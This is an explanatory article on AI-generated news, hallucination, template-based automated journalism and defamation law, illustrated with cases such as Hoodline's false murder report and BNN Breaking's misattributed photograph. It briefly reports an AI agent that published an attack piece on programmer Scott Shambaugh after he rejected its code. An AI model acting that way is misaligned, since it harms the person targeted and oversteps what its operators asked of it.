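# AI-written journalism and hit pieces: defamatory and deceptive uses of generated text

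## The basic terms: generated articles, hit pieces and defamation

AI-written journalism is news text that a computer program writes, wholly or mostly, and that appears in the same places and form as a reporter's work. News organisations have published automated reports on company results and similar subjects for years. More recently, people have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to fill websites with imitation news. Some of these articles have accused named people of things they did not do. Some of this harm was deliberate, but much of it was not, and defamation law, which developed around human authors and editors, now has to deal with both.

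In January 2026 the Associated Press, an American news agency, published a short item on Apple's quarterly results. Apple had earned $42.1 billion, or $2.84 a share, while analysts had expected $2.65 a share. Software, rather than a reporter, wrote the item. A note at the end of the item, *Apple* (2026), credits the text to Automated Insights, a company whose software turns data into sentences, and the figures to Zacks Investment Research.

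In October 2024, Hoodline, a local news site in the United States, published an automated article reporting a murder charge against the district attorney of San Mateo County, California. Nobody had charged the district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe, with anything. His office was prosecuting another man and had posted about the case on X. According to Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA*, the software joined the account's name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", to the defendant's name, which began the post, so the article described a nonexistent district attorney facing trial for a killing. A tiny "AI" icon appeared beside the byline, but Techdirt's writer had not looked at the byline and doubted that he would have noticed the icon if he had.

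### Language models, hallucinations and AI agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. This process does not itself involve looking anything up, although many products now add a search step. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memorandum to clients from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how the model fills the gap where reliable information is missing, sometimes with invented facts, sources or entire narratives, without sounding any less authoritative.

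Such a statement, with no basis in the model's sources or in fact, is a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) traced hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. During early training, a model that cannot tell false statements from true ones will produce some of each, as a matter of statistics. Later, developers tune and compare models on tests that reward guessing, so a model that scores well on many of them has, in effect, learned to guess. For example, if a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing.

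Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which summarises an international review of the field. But even a low error rate still produces a steady supply of false stories on sites that publish hundreds or thousands of articles a day.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse, post or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. An ordinary chatbot returns its text to the user, who decides what to do with it, while an agent with access to a blog can publish the text itself. One agent did this when it posted an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code.

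### Defamation, fact and opinion

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, that harms that person's reputation. In the United States the details vary from state to state, but in Quinn Emanuel's summary a plaintiff has to prove four things:

- the defendant published the statement to a third party;
- it was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff;
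- the defendant was at fault;
- it harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

"Published" has a broader meaning here than in a newsroom, because one reader other than the plaintiff is enough. Harm to reputation means lowering someone "in the estimation of the community" or deterring others from dealing with them, according to the legal wording reproduced in Open Casebook's *Defamation*. EFF's *Defamation*, a guide from a digital rights group, gives negligence as the minimum level of fault, and public figures have to meet a much harder test called actual malice.

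Under Canadian law, the plaintiff has to prove less. *When AI Speaks for Itself* (Reingold, Danaher and Burns, 2026) lists three elements: the words would lower the plaintiff's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, they referred to the plaintiff, and they reached at least one other person. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was careless or meant harm. This difference matters for generated text because it is often hard to find anyone who knew what the article contained before it appeared.

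Only statements of fact can defame. In an example from the law firm Bona Law, writing that Joe's Diner has the worst mashed potatoes in the city is an opinion, while writing that it puts motor oil in the potatoes is a statement of fact, which somebody could check and which could be defamatory if false. Adding "in my view" to the claim about motor oil would not protect it. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* explains that the protection covers opinions that do not imply facts, and a reader would still conclude that there was oil in the food. A generated article that calls a prosecutor incompetent is therefore legally much safer than one that reports a murder charge against him.

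### Hit pieces and deceptive publication

"Hit piece" is a journalist's term with no legal definition. The Oxford Learner's Dictionary definition, quoted in the Powell Tribune column *New York journalists sowed disinformation in Wyoming*, is limited to deliberate attempts to make someone look bad with information that only appears to be true. Wiktionary's definition, under *hit piece*, is looser and includes information that is merely biased. The looser sense is more useful because a writer can do serious damage by choosing and arranging true facts. A hit piece is therefore a published article meant to damage a named person or organisation, whether its individual statements are true or false. The label deserves some caution because the target is often the one applying it (the Powell Tribune columnist was complaining about an article on himself or herself), and targets are not well placed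 to know what a writer intended.

Deceptive publication misleads readers about what happened, who wrote the text or what kind of outlet it comes from. It need not hurt anyone's reputation. In January 2026 a Facebook account falsely claimed that Kim Caldwell, a basketball coach at the University of Tennessee, had given $2 million in sponsorship earnings to build a centre for homeless people. When a reporter from the News and Sentinel (2026) asked about the story, Caldwell answered, "That's AI." A link in the post led to more fake articles, pop-ups and advertisements. Readers were the victims, and Caldwell would have had difficulty arguing that the story injured her reputation, since it made her look generous.

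Generated articles, hit pieces and defamation often overlap, but a text can be one without being the others. Suppose a man with a grudge has a language model search the public record on his neighbour, and then publishes, under his own name, an accurate account of her unpaid tax bill, her divorce and her speeding fines. The account is a hit piece but not defamation, because truthful statements do not create liability for defamation. The Digital Media Law Project's *Defamation* adds that publishing highly private information may bring another kind of liability.

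The protection for true statements that the Digital Media Law Project sets out is harder to rely on when a language model arranges them, because true statements can combine to imply something false. Quinn Emanuel gives the example of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator who sued Microsoft in 2023. Its search engine, Bing, had produced a summary that described his career and then, after the word "however", gave the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each half was accurate, but they described different men. Someone with a grudge who published a paragraph like that would lose the protection of truth, even if they had invented none of the facts.

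A newspaper can defame someone without setting out to attack him. In August 2026 an Alabama jury awarded $9.25 million to a college basketball player because The New York Times had wrongly reported that he was at the scene of a fatal shooting (ESPN, *Jury rules N.Y. Times defamed Bama hoops player*, 2026). The dispute concerned conventional reporting. Sincere belief in a story helps an American defendant, though a private plaintiff can still win by proving carelessness. It helps less in England. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper thought it had made up an adulterer called Artemus Jones, but a London barrister had the same name. The House of Lords held that a publisher's intention does not matter if reasonable readers would take the article to refer to a real person.

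An accurate article under an invented byline harms nobody's reputation, but it deceives readers about who is telling them the news and who checked it. Hoodline credited its murder story to "Eileen Vargas", one of many made-up reporters on the site, according to a Futurism article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The byline would have been false even if the story had been correct. Sometimes the outlet is deceived too. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes how the Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column by a fake author and grew suspicious only when an invoice arrived in a different name.

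An invented name can also turn out to belong to a real person. In August 2025 the Daily Mail published an article under the byline "Anna Melton", in which the writer "confessed" to taking cocaine at a child's birthday party. A real Anna Melton, a former journalist working in public relations, had young sons and a husband in IT, just as the article described. *Artemus Jones in the 21st Century* (Cochrane, 2026), written by her solicitor, recounts the case. She suspected that a language model had produced the piece. The publisher denied this and at first maintained that it had made up the name and the story. It later apologised and paid substantial damages. The made-up byline made the article defamatory, whether or not software was involved.

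### Who may answer for a text

An AI system cannot itself be sued, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Reingold and colleagues therefore focus on the people and companies that design, deploy or control it. The developer trains the language model. The operator sets up and runs an AI agent. The publisher makes a statement available to others, and may be a newspaper, a website owner or an operator whose agent posts to a blog. A distributor, such as a search engine or a news portal, passes on what others have published.

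One person can have several of these roles, and one article can involve people who never spoke to each other. BNN Breaking, a site based in Hong Kong, published a story about an Irish broadcaster on trial for alleged sexual misconduct and illustrated it with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a Dublin DJ who had nothing to do with the case. The New York Times' *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024) describes what happened. BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, also described himself as the founder of the AI tool that wrote its stories. The article reached many Irish readers because Microsoft's portal MSN featured it. The angry emails went to Kasturi Chakraborty, a journalist in India, because the tool had put her name on the story at random. Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft.

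Reporters who use a chatbot for research can pass its errors on to readers. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* gives the example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player and prints the answer unchecked, including an arrest of a different player with the same name. The player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. It is far from clear whether the company published anything. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*, calls the identity of the publisher one of the most difficult questions in this area of English law. The reporter and the newspaper are in a weaker position, because repeating a falsehood counts as publication.

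### Intention and the decision to publish

Sorting these cases by whether anyone meant to deceive and whether a person decided to publish the particular text is more useful than sorting them by type of software.

The answer to the second question appears to be yes for BNN's later coverage of Fanning. After he sued, the site ran a story accusing him of "desperate tactics", and former employees told The New York Times that Chahal habitually used the site to pursue grudges. The story is a hit piece whether a person or a program wrote it.

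A person can also decide to publish generated text without meaning to mislead anyone. The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) reports on a person who asked an AI tool for a video script about the death of a livestreamer, had it add material from online reports, and recorded the result word for word. According to the script, the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor ordered rest. The streamer's management agency sued. The defendant produced a screen recording to show that the AI had written the script from published articles, but the court held that anyone who publishes generated text has a duty to check it, and that this defendant had neither checked the sources nor named them. It ordered an apology and compensation without needing to find that the defendant intended to deceive.

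Hoodline is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database's *AI News Site Hoodline San Jose Erroneously Misidentifies San Mateo District Attorney* classes the murder story as unintentional, which seems right for the accusation, but the invented reporter in the byline was deliberate. The answer to the first question can therefore differ within a single page. There is no sign that an editor chose to run the story, though somebody had chosen to run a site where software could publish without an editor.

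AI agents widen that gap between setting up a system and choosing what it publishes. An operator may give an agent a general task and learn of an article only after strangers have read it. Reingold and colleagues think a Canadian court could still hold the operator liable, either for the objectives given to the agent or for failing to build in safeguards. They add that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it will be for whoever controls it to claim only a passive role. Much would depend on what the operator had asked for. Discussing users who republish a chatbot's claims, Quinn Emanuel point out that generated text is easier to litigate over than gossip or anonymous letters in one respect, because the prompts, the outputs and what the user did next may all survive as a written record.

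## How language models differ from template-based automated journalism

Different kinds of software produced the Associated Press item on Apple's profits and Hoodline's false murder story. The AP uses template-based automated journalism, in which a program inserts data into sentences that people wrote in advance. Newsrooms published such stories for years before language models could write a usable article, and the mistakes in them are a useful comparison for the mistakes in generated text.

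### How a template turns data into a story

Template-based automated journalism starts with structured data, meaning information in fixed fields, such as a spreadsheet of match results. In the AP's version, described in Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* (2015), analysts at Zacks Investment Research collect the figures the AP wants from company filings, press releases and share prices. They compile these into a feed that goes to Wordsmith, Automated Insights' writing program.

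People then have to write the rules that pick the angle. Philana Patterson, an AP editor who had written thousands of earnings stories, began with what a reporter would want to know: whether the company made a profit, beat the analysts' forecasts, and did better than a year earlier. She and her colleagues settled on a handful of storylines, which developers at Automated Insights turned into code. A reporter can sense when a result is far from the forecast, but a program needs exact ranges. The range determines the wording and whether the headline mentions a missed forecast. In sport, the rules might choose between a "strong team effort" and a team that "came out of a slump" (Diakopoulos, 2019, *Automated Content Production*).

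Each angle has prewritten sentences with gaps for names and numbers. Diakopoulos compares the simplest kind to Mad Libs, the fill-in-the-blank party game. More elaborate systems also conjugate verbs, rotate synonyms and switch to a footballer's surname at the second mention. At RADAR, a British service that supplies local papers, journalists write text fragments and attach if-then-else rules to them. Nieman Lab gives the example of an earthquake report whose adjective changes with the size of the quake. Diakopoulos reports that four RADAR writers could produce fifteen templates a week, each yielding about 250 local versions, or about 3,750 articles in total.

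The last step is publication, with or without an editor's review. AP editors read every automated earnings story in the first quarter of the project, but by 2015 most were published without review. Editing also works differently, because correcting one story doesn't prevent the same error in the next. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, used similar software to write profiles of 52,000 schools. Most of the early drafts had errors, usually a figure in the wrong part of the text. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code, which removed each error from every later profile.

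The Associated Press's *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* is a typical template-based story. It gives the company's net income, income per share, analysts' average forecast, revenue and change in share price, but does not explain any of these figures. Diakopoulos writes that templates can cover who, what, where and when, but that why and how are harder. The AP could have added more analysis but left it out to protect accuracy. But in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, Roush (2018) reports complaints that some stories had correct figures but too little context to make sense of them, for example after a merger.

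### Quakebot, the AP's earnings stories and Heliograf

Quakebot is the Los Angeles Times's program for reporting earthquakes. When the US Geological Survey sends an alert about a quake of magnitude 3.0 or more, Quakebot copies the details into a template, and a story can be online in under five minutes. Nieman Reports dates the program to 2011, while the newspaper told iMediaEthics in 2017 that it had used it for about five years. A city editor chose the 3.0 threshold, which some critics thought produced too many stories about minor tremors.

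The AP's project was much larger. Before it began in July 2014, AP reporters wrote about 300 earnings stories a quarter. Colford announced in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that the agency would produce up to 4,400 short automated ones. White reported in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that the number had passed 3,000 by early 2015, and Nieman Reports put it at about 3,500 later that year. Many of the companies had never had AP coverage before, and investors seem to have acted on the new stories. Diakopoulos describes a study of 2,433 such companies in which trading volume rose by about 11% at those that received automated stories, relative to those that did not.

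The Washington Post built its own system, Heliograf, and introduced it to the public at the Rio Olympics in August 2016. Heliograf produced around 850 articles in its first year, about 500 of them on the American elections, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Washington Post bot gets a floor exercise in Rio* (2016) explains that if a score fell outside the range developers had set as possible, even for a world record, the system alerted the newsroom and a reporter looked into it.

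### Two failures that began in the data

In July 2015 Netflix reported a profit of 6 cents a share. Analysts had expected about 4, but the AP reported in its headline that Netflix had missed the forecasts. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* identified the probable cause the same day. Netflix had just split its stock, replacing each old share with seven new ones, each worth a seventh as much. The AP's story compared the profit on a new share with the analysts' forecast of 32 cents for an old one.

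The same mix-up also made the reported change in share price wrong. The story said the price had fallen 71% since January, although an investor's holding had more than doubled in value. Business Insider's *Humans: 1, Robots: 0* explains that the price of a single share had dropped from around $700 to about $98 overnight without costing shareholders anything. According to Nieman Reports, the data feed should have accounted for the split, and Wordsmith had no alert for implausible changes. Diakopoulos writes that by 2019 the AP had checks for wild swings in the data. The agency corrected the story, but uncorrected copies stayed online because other outlets had already republished it.

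Quakebot's best-known mistake came in June 2017, when it reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, California. The earthquake was real but had happened on June 29, 1925. When researchers at the California Institute of Technology tried to update its entry in the USGS database, a software fault changed the year to 2025 and set off an email alert. Quakebot turned the alert into a story, and the newspaper's account posted an automated tweet. The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* adds that few other news organisations reacted, because the date on the email was eight years in the future, which a one-line rule against future dates would have caught before the story ran.

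The newspaper told iMediaEthics that an editor reviews each Quakebot post before publication. If so, either the editor missed the date or the tweet went out without review. The USGS emailed its subscribers a correction about an hour after the alert, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday by mistake* (2017).

In both cases the program applied its rules correctly to a wrong number, and people could trace the mistake to a particular data field within a day or so. The AP says nearly all its errors start with bad data. Patterson told Nieman Reports that only two published errors in roughly the first year had come from the algorithm instead. The AP had an interest in keeping that figure low, and she declined to give exact error rates, but the two well-known failures fit her description.

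### One earnings record, two methods

Suppose a feed contains this record for an invented company:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Company | Tarn Valley Tools |
| Period | Second quarter |
| Revenue | $41.2 million |
| Revenue a year earlier | $38.0 million |

A template program first calculates that revenue rising from $38.0 million to $41.2 million is an increase of 8.4%. A rule selects "rose" if the change is positive and "fell" if it is negative. The program then fills the gaps in a prewritten sentence and publishes "Tarn Valley Tools' revenue rose 8.4% to $41.2 million in the second quarter."

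Suppose someone leaves out the decimal point and types 380 for last year's revenue. The program calculates the change as (41.2 − 380) / 380, or about −0.89, and publishes "revenue fell 89%". This could do damage if shareholders believed it. But anyone who looks at the record will find the mistake, and a rule that holds every change of more than 50% for an editor would catch it before publication.

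A language model given the correct record and asked for a short news story will probably get the 8.4% right and write a livelier sentence than a template would. But it may then add, "The results came two weeks after the resignation of the company's finance director," even though the record has no field for staff changes. If the company has a finance director who has not resigned, the story has made a false statement about a real, identifiable person. If the model also mentions "questions about the accounts", the director may have a case for defamation.

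Neither the 50% rule nor a program that compares the story's numbers with the record helps here, because the numbers are correct. Someone has to check where each claim in the text came from, which takes much of the time that the automation was supposed to save.

### Why a model adds details

A language model chooses each piece of text by calculating a probability for every possible next piece, based on all the preceding text, including the record. The record makes "41.2" far more probable than any other figure after "rose 8.4% to $", which is why the numbers are usually correct.

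The record contains nothing to complete the phrase "The results came two weeks after", so the model continues it from patterns in its training text. Earnings stories often mention a resignation, a merger or a lawsuit at that point, and any of these would fit. Once "resignation" is in the text, a job title becomes a likely continuation, and then perhaps a reason. No step in this process compares the sentence with the record.

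This account is correct but incomplete. Kalai and colleagues warn against blaming errors entirely on word-by-word writing, since people also produce one word at a time. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. A model's probabilities can be used for sorting by treating statements above a certain probability as true and the rest as false. Under the conditions they set out, a model that sorts badly this way must also make errors when it writes, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate.

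Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their standard example, because no pattern connects a person with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its early training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

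The 20% figure describes a model before developers have tuned it, and a model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know". The reasoning still implies that a model writing from memory is more likely to invent things about people who have had little press coverage, and false claims about them are also less likely to seem odd to readers. A fact about a county official may appear in only one article, while facts about a film star appear in thousands.

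*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is a mathematical proof that every language model will hallucinate on at least one possible input, though a model could still make almost no mistakes on earnings records. The second, which is more relevant to hit pieces, is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A request for an article about a councillor's corruption presupposes that the councillor is corrupt, and this training makes the model somewhat more likely to agree.

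### How far source documents help

Giving a language model the source documents and telling it to use nothing else does not always prevent hallucination. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, on a task that resembles reporting. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed American ban on TikTok, and asked three tools five questions, supplying 10, 100 or all 300 documents at a time. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents.

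The tools seldom invented people or figures, though several hallucinations included made-up quotations. More often, the tools overinterpreted their sources. One answer presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. Others dropped the attribution from a claim, so that a senator's opinion about TikTok became a statement of fact. This mistake is more serious in a story about a person than in one about an app, because it can turn "the lawsuit alleges that he took the money" into "he took the money".

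The sample was small, a single researcher marked all the answers, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler task that is closer to writing an earnings story. Nine models with downloadable weights had to express one to nine facts in one or a few sentences. The two largest models added unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7% of their outputs, while the smallest did so in 3.6% to 12.8%.

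Kochelka and colleagues also supplied false facts to test whether the models would replace them with what they had learned in training. Mostly they did not. Among the exceptions, Meta's Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain and wrote the correct year, 1620. The same tendency might correct Tarn Valley Tools' missing decimal point, but it could also introduce errors when a newspaper's data are surprising and correct.

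Models have improved a good deal at this. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, describe a 2024 experiment in which small open models wrote weather reports, ice hockey summaries and other texts from data. Between 76% and 86% of the texts had at least one error. Those texts were longer and the count covered all factual and semantic errors, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 0.6%. Song and colleagues reduced the error rates of small models in all five subject areas by training them on texts that a larger model had written from similar data.

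At the AP's volume of 3,500 of these stories a quarter, a 0.6% rate would mean about 21 stories a quarter with something unsupported in them, compared with the two algorithmic errors Patterson counted in roughly a year. The comparison is rough because news stories are longer than the test sentences, which would raise the number, and better models would lower it. A rate below 1% is also hard to measure precisely, because another language model did the grading and agreed exactly with human graders on only about two-thirds of a sample. Even so, good models with good data seem to add very little unsupported material.

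### Earlier text generators

Programs were generating text automatically before language models existed. Website owners used article spinners to attract visitors from search engines. These programs replaced words in an existing article with synonyms so that the copy would pass as new. The results were often barely readable, but they only had to get past a search engine. SCIgen, a program by three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assembled nonsense computer science papers from a hand-written grammar. A conference accepted one in 2005, although the papers could fool only people who did not read them properly.

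Early programs that learned from examples were not obviously better than templates. Diakopoulos quotes one program's summary of an article about a Formula One race: "He quizzed after Nico Rosberg accused Lewis Hamilton of pulling off such a manoeuvre". Diakopoulos thought news agencies preferred templates partly because garbled text like this would damage their credibility, and he warned that purely statistical methods could introduce unpredictable errors.

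When his book came out in 2019, the objection about garbled text was already going out of date. In February of that year, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening paragraph in fluent English. The company held back the full version until November, citing the risk of misuse. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) presented Grover, a model that could write a whole article to fit a given headline in the style of a given outlet. Human raters found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The researchers had built Grover to study how to detect such articles, but it also showed that fluent writing no longer implied a human author. The unpredictable errors remained but had become harder to notice. A later audit of the American press found that generated text had since spread to ordinary newspapers.

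### A difference in kind or in degree

Anyone who has a template-based program's sentences and rules can list every statement it could publish, leaving blanks for names and numbers. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, so its errors can include crimes and quotations that appear in no source. The same flexibility lets anyone request an article about any person, so a tailored attack costs almost nothing. This difference is one argument against the view, held by some people, that automated journalism is one long development in which computers gradually took over more of the writing.

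Templates can also produce defamatory or misleading stories. If a clerk mixed up the columns for defendants and witnesses, the template "[Name] of [town] faces a charge of [offence]" would produce a false report about every witness in the county, faster than any reporter could. Diakopoulos discusses a programmer who builds a system to defame people on purpose, and thinks that a court could find actual malice. He adds that an organisation might be liable to a private individual merely for failing to clean its data or check the output. An outsider who broke into the AP's data feed and changed a company's earnings could also mislead investors and trade on the result.

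Templates can defame and deceive, but a person has to write the sentence about criminal charges into the template, where an editor can see it and ask what happens if the data are wrong. The AP's earnings templates, as far as anyone has described them, contain no sentence about theft, so a typing error in the data from Zacks could not make them accuse Apple's chief executive of it.

Hoodline illustrates this well because it has used automation for years. In 2019, Diakopoulos mentions it as a San Francisco site experimenting with local restaurant stories based on data from the review service Yelp. If that system had joined a name to the wrong fact, a café might have received another café's rating. The 2024 murder story made much the same mistake, as did ProPublica's first drafts with their misplaced figures, but the software was now working from police and court news, with no fixed set of sentences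 to limit the damage.

A publisher can restrict what a language model writes. For example, a newsroom could have a model draft templates, have an editor approve them, and use ordinary software to produce the daily stories. In 2013 Thomson Reuters demonstrated a research system along these lines, which extracted templates from old articles and chose the best one for each new sentence. A system like that is as limited as any other template program, even if a language model wrote its templates.

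Kochelka and colleagues' results show that a language model writing freely from a supplied record will usually keep to it, so in day-to-day use it may look just like a template. But a template's construction limits what it can produce, so an editor can rule out an invented resignation by reading the template once. Because the model can still depart from the record, the editor has to read every story it generates.

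A language model is closer to a human reporter than to a template in the range of things it might write. Reporters can also write anything, and some have invented sources and whole events. But a reporter who makes up a resignation generally knows it is false. If a model makes one up and the story is published without anyone reading it first, there may be nobody who knew it was false.

The argument about cost is weaker for a single attack, because a man with a grudge against his neighbour could already write a false story in an evening. People also mass-produced false stories before language models. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles ran more than a hundred websites full of made-up or copied stories about American politics to earn advertising income. BNN Breaking, which used software to write its articles, still had journalists on its staff.

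Before language models, people could not produce large numbers of articles that were each tailored to an individual. A template is worth writing only when many stories share it. RADAR's writers could spend a day or more on each template because it would serve 250 places, but a template about one woman's divorce can be used only once. Human writers can tailor every article, but they have to be paid for each one.

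Suppose a writer charges $20 per article and a language model costs $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words). A 600-word article takes about 800 tokens, so generating it costs less than one cent. A thousand articles, each attacking a different person, would cost $20,000 from the writer and about $8 from the model.

These are assumed prices, and they cover only the writing. Somebody still has to find material on each target, put the articles online and get people to read them. AI agents can do some of the searching and posting, which lowers those costs too, but they cannot guarantee an audience. An attack on an obscure person may have very few readers, but it may still do harm if one of them is an employer looking up a job applicant.

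## False accusations and invented quotations that nobody intended

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. An error is a false statement by someone who was trying to get it right. Fabrication is making something up and presenting it as real, such as writing quotations for an interview that never took place. Fabrication used to imply lying, because a reporter can hardly make up an interview without knowing it. But now a language model can produce a quotation that nobody said, and a reporter can publish it believing it is real.

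The publisher Mediahuis suspended Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, after NRC reported invented quotations in 15 of his 53 articles, according to *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). In March 2026 he said that he had worked from AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate", and should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted had searched for the original remark and found that there wasn't one. That person disagreed with him in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), because a paraphrase restates something a person said.

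The columnist is right that the quotations were fabrications, however they came about. But if Vandermeersch believed they were real, publishing them was an error, not a lie. In his apology, he also mentions quotations that reflected his own interpretation of what people had said, and those are harder to blame on software.

When software produces a falsehood and nobody reads it before publication, neither "error" nor "lie" fits well, because both words describe what somebody believed about the statement, and nobody had any belief about it. "Fabrication" still fits if the statement has no source. The closest term for the publisher's attitude may be "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in *On Bullshit* for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A publisher who knows that some of today's articles are false, and does not try to find out which, comes close to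 that. The same publisher may also be lying in the ordinary sense, for example by telling readers that an editor checks every article.

### How BNN Breaking accused the wrong broadcaster

BNN Breaking's story about the Dublin DJ Dave Fanning may not have contained a single invented sentence. The full version of the newspaper investigation into the site, The New York Times' *It Looked Like a Reliable News Site* (2024), gives enough detail to follow what happened:

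1. An Irish broadcaster was facing trial over alleged sexual misconduct. A court order barred the press from naming him, and news of the case was trending.
2. BNN used an AI chatbot to paraphrase another outlet's report, according to a BNN employee.
3. A photograph of Fanning appeared at the top of the new version. The newspaper presumes that the software picked it as a generic image of a "prominent Irish broadcaster".
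4. MSN promoted the story. For hours it was on the default homepage of anyone in Ireland who used Microsoft's Edge browser.
5. The story disappeared from both sites a day later. Fanning's lawyers contacted BNN and never received a reply.

The headline was true of somebody, and the photograph did show Fanning. The false accusation came from putting them together, as in Bing's summary of the two men called Battle. An editor who checked only the text would have found nothing wrong, but one who looked at the whole page could have caught the error without knowing anything about Irish broadcasting. The source article named nobody, so BNN had no basis for showing any recognisable face.

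BNN had staff who could have checked its stories. Dozens of journalists, mostly freelancers with little experience, worked remotely from countries such as Pakistan, Egypt and Nigeria for about $1,000 a month. Hemin Bakir, who worked for the site from Iraq for almost a year, said they began by putting other outlets' articles into the tool and "validating" the results, or checking them for errors. Unvalidated stories carried a generic byline such as BNN Newsroom.

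Eventually the tool was producing hundreds or even thousands of stories a day. If checking one story against its source took half an hour, checking a thousand would take more than sixty people a full eight-hour day. Gurbaksh Chahal, the site's founder, told Bakir to concentrate on stories that had a lot of readers, such as those on MSN, so the check came after publication. For the Fanning story, it would have come when the photograph was already on Irish homepages.

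Publishing at this pace continued after BNN. In October 2026, Waugh reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* that one writer, apparently using AI heavily, was producing most of the business news site Quartz. Fifty stories in an eight-hour day would leave less than ten minutes to find, write and check each one.

Chahal also insisted on putting journalists' names on stories that the tool had written. Until then, a careful reader could have recognised an unchecked story by its generic byline. Employees told Chahal that they were getting complaints about stories they had not known carried their names. When Bakir objected that the practice endangered their careers, Chahal fired him on WhatsApp.

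The AI Incident Database's *Incident 753* lists the main cause of the harm at BNN as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", labels that a program assigned. They are probably right about the photograph, but they leave out Chahal's decisions about volume, checking and bylines. They are a worse fit for BNN's treatment of a lawyer who complained that a story had invented quotations from him. BNN removed him from the story and changed its date, which made the story appear older than the opinion column he believed the quotations came from. The invented quotations may have been an accident, but the new date looks like an attempt to hide where the material came from.

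### The district attorney "charged with murder"

In October 2024, Hoodline San Jose ran the headline "San Mateo County DA charged with murder amid ongoing search for victim's remains", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The murder charge was real and the victim's body was still missing, but the defendant was not the district attorney, Stephen Wagstaffe.

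The article contained a clue that something was wrong. It cited the district attorney's office as its source for the arrest and described the office's part in the investigation, so the office appeared to have helped arrest its own head and then announced it on X. Techdirt's writer, who lives in the county, at first wondered whether another office had taken over the case to avoid a conflict of interest, but he worked out the truth by reading further. An editor could have done so in less than a minute by looking up the name of the county's district attorney, and might also have wondered why no other outlet had such a big story.

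It is unclear whether an editor read the article before publication. Gold reports in *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* that Zachary Chen, chief executive of Hoodline's parent company, said earlier in 2024 that the site had dozens of editors who oversaw each article before publication. If editors were still reading every article in October, one approved a murder accusation against the county's chief prosecutor without looking up his name. Otherwise, Hoodline was misleading the public about its checks, which is worse than a mistaken headline. Chen may also have meant only that editors supervised the system, not that they read each article.

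After Techdirt's report, Hoodline added a note to the article. In the note, according to Futurism, Hoodline attributed the problem to a "typo" that had created "ambiguity" about whether the district attorney and the accused were different people. But the software had misidentified the person the story was about, which is not a typing error. Google News had also recommended the article to readers, including Techdirt's writer, so the error had passed through a second company's system.

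### Words that Scott Shambaugh never wrote

On February 13, 2026, the American technology site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent's attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. The article attributed several quotations to his blog that did not appear there. In one, he supposedly warned that the content agents publish about people "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had not written the quotations and that Ars Technica had not contacted him.

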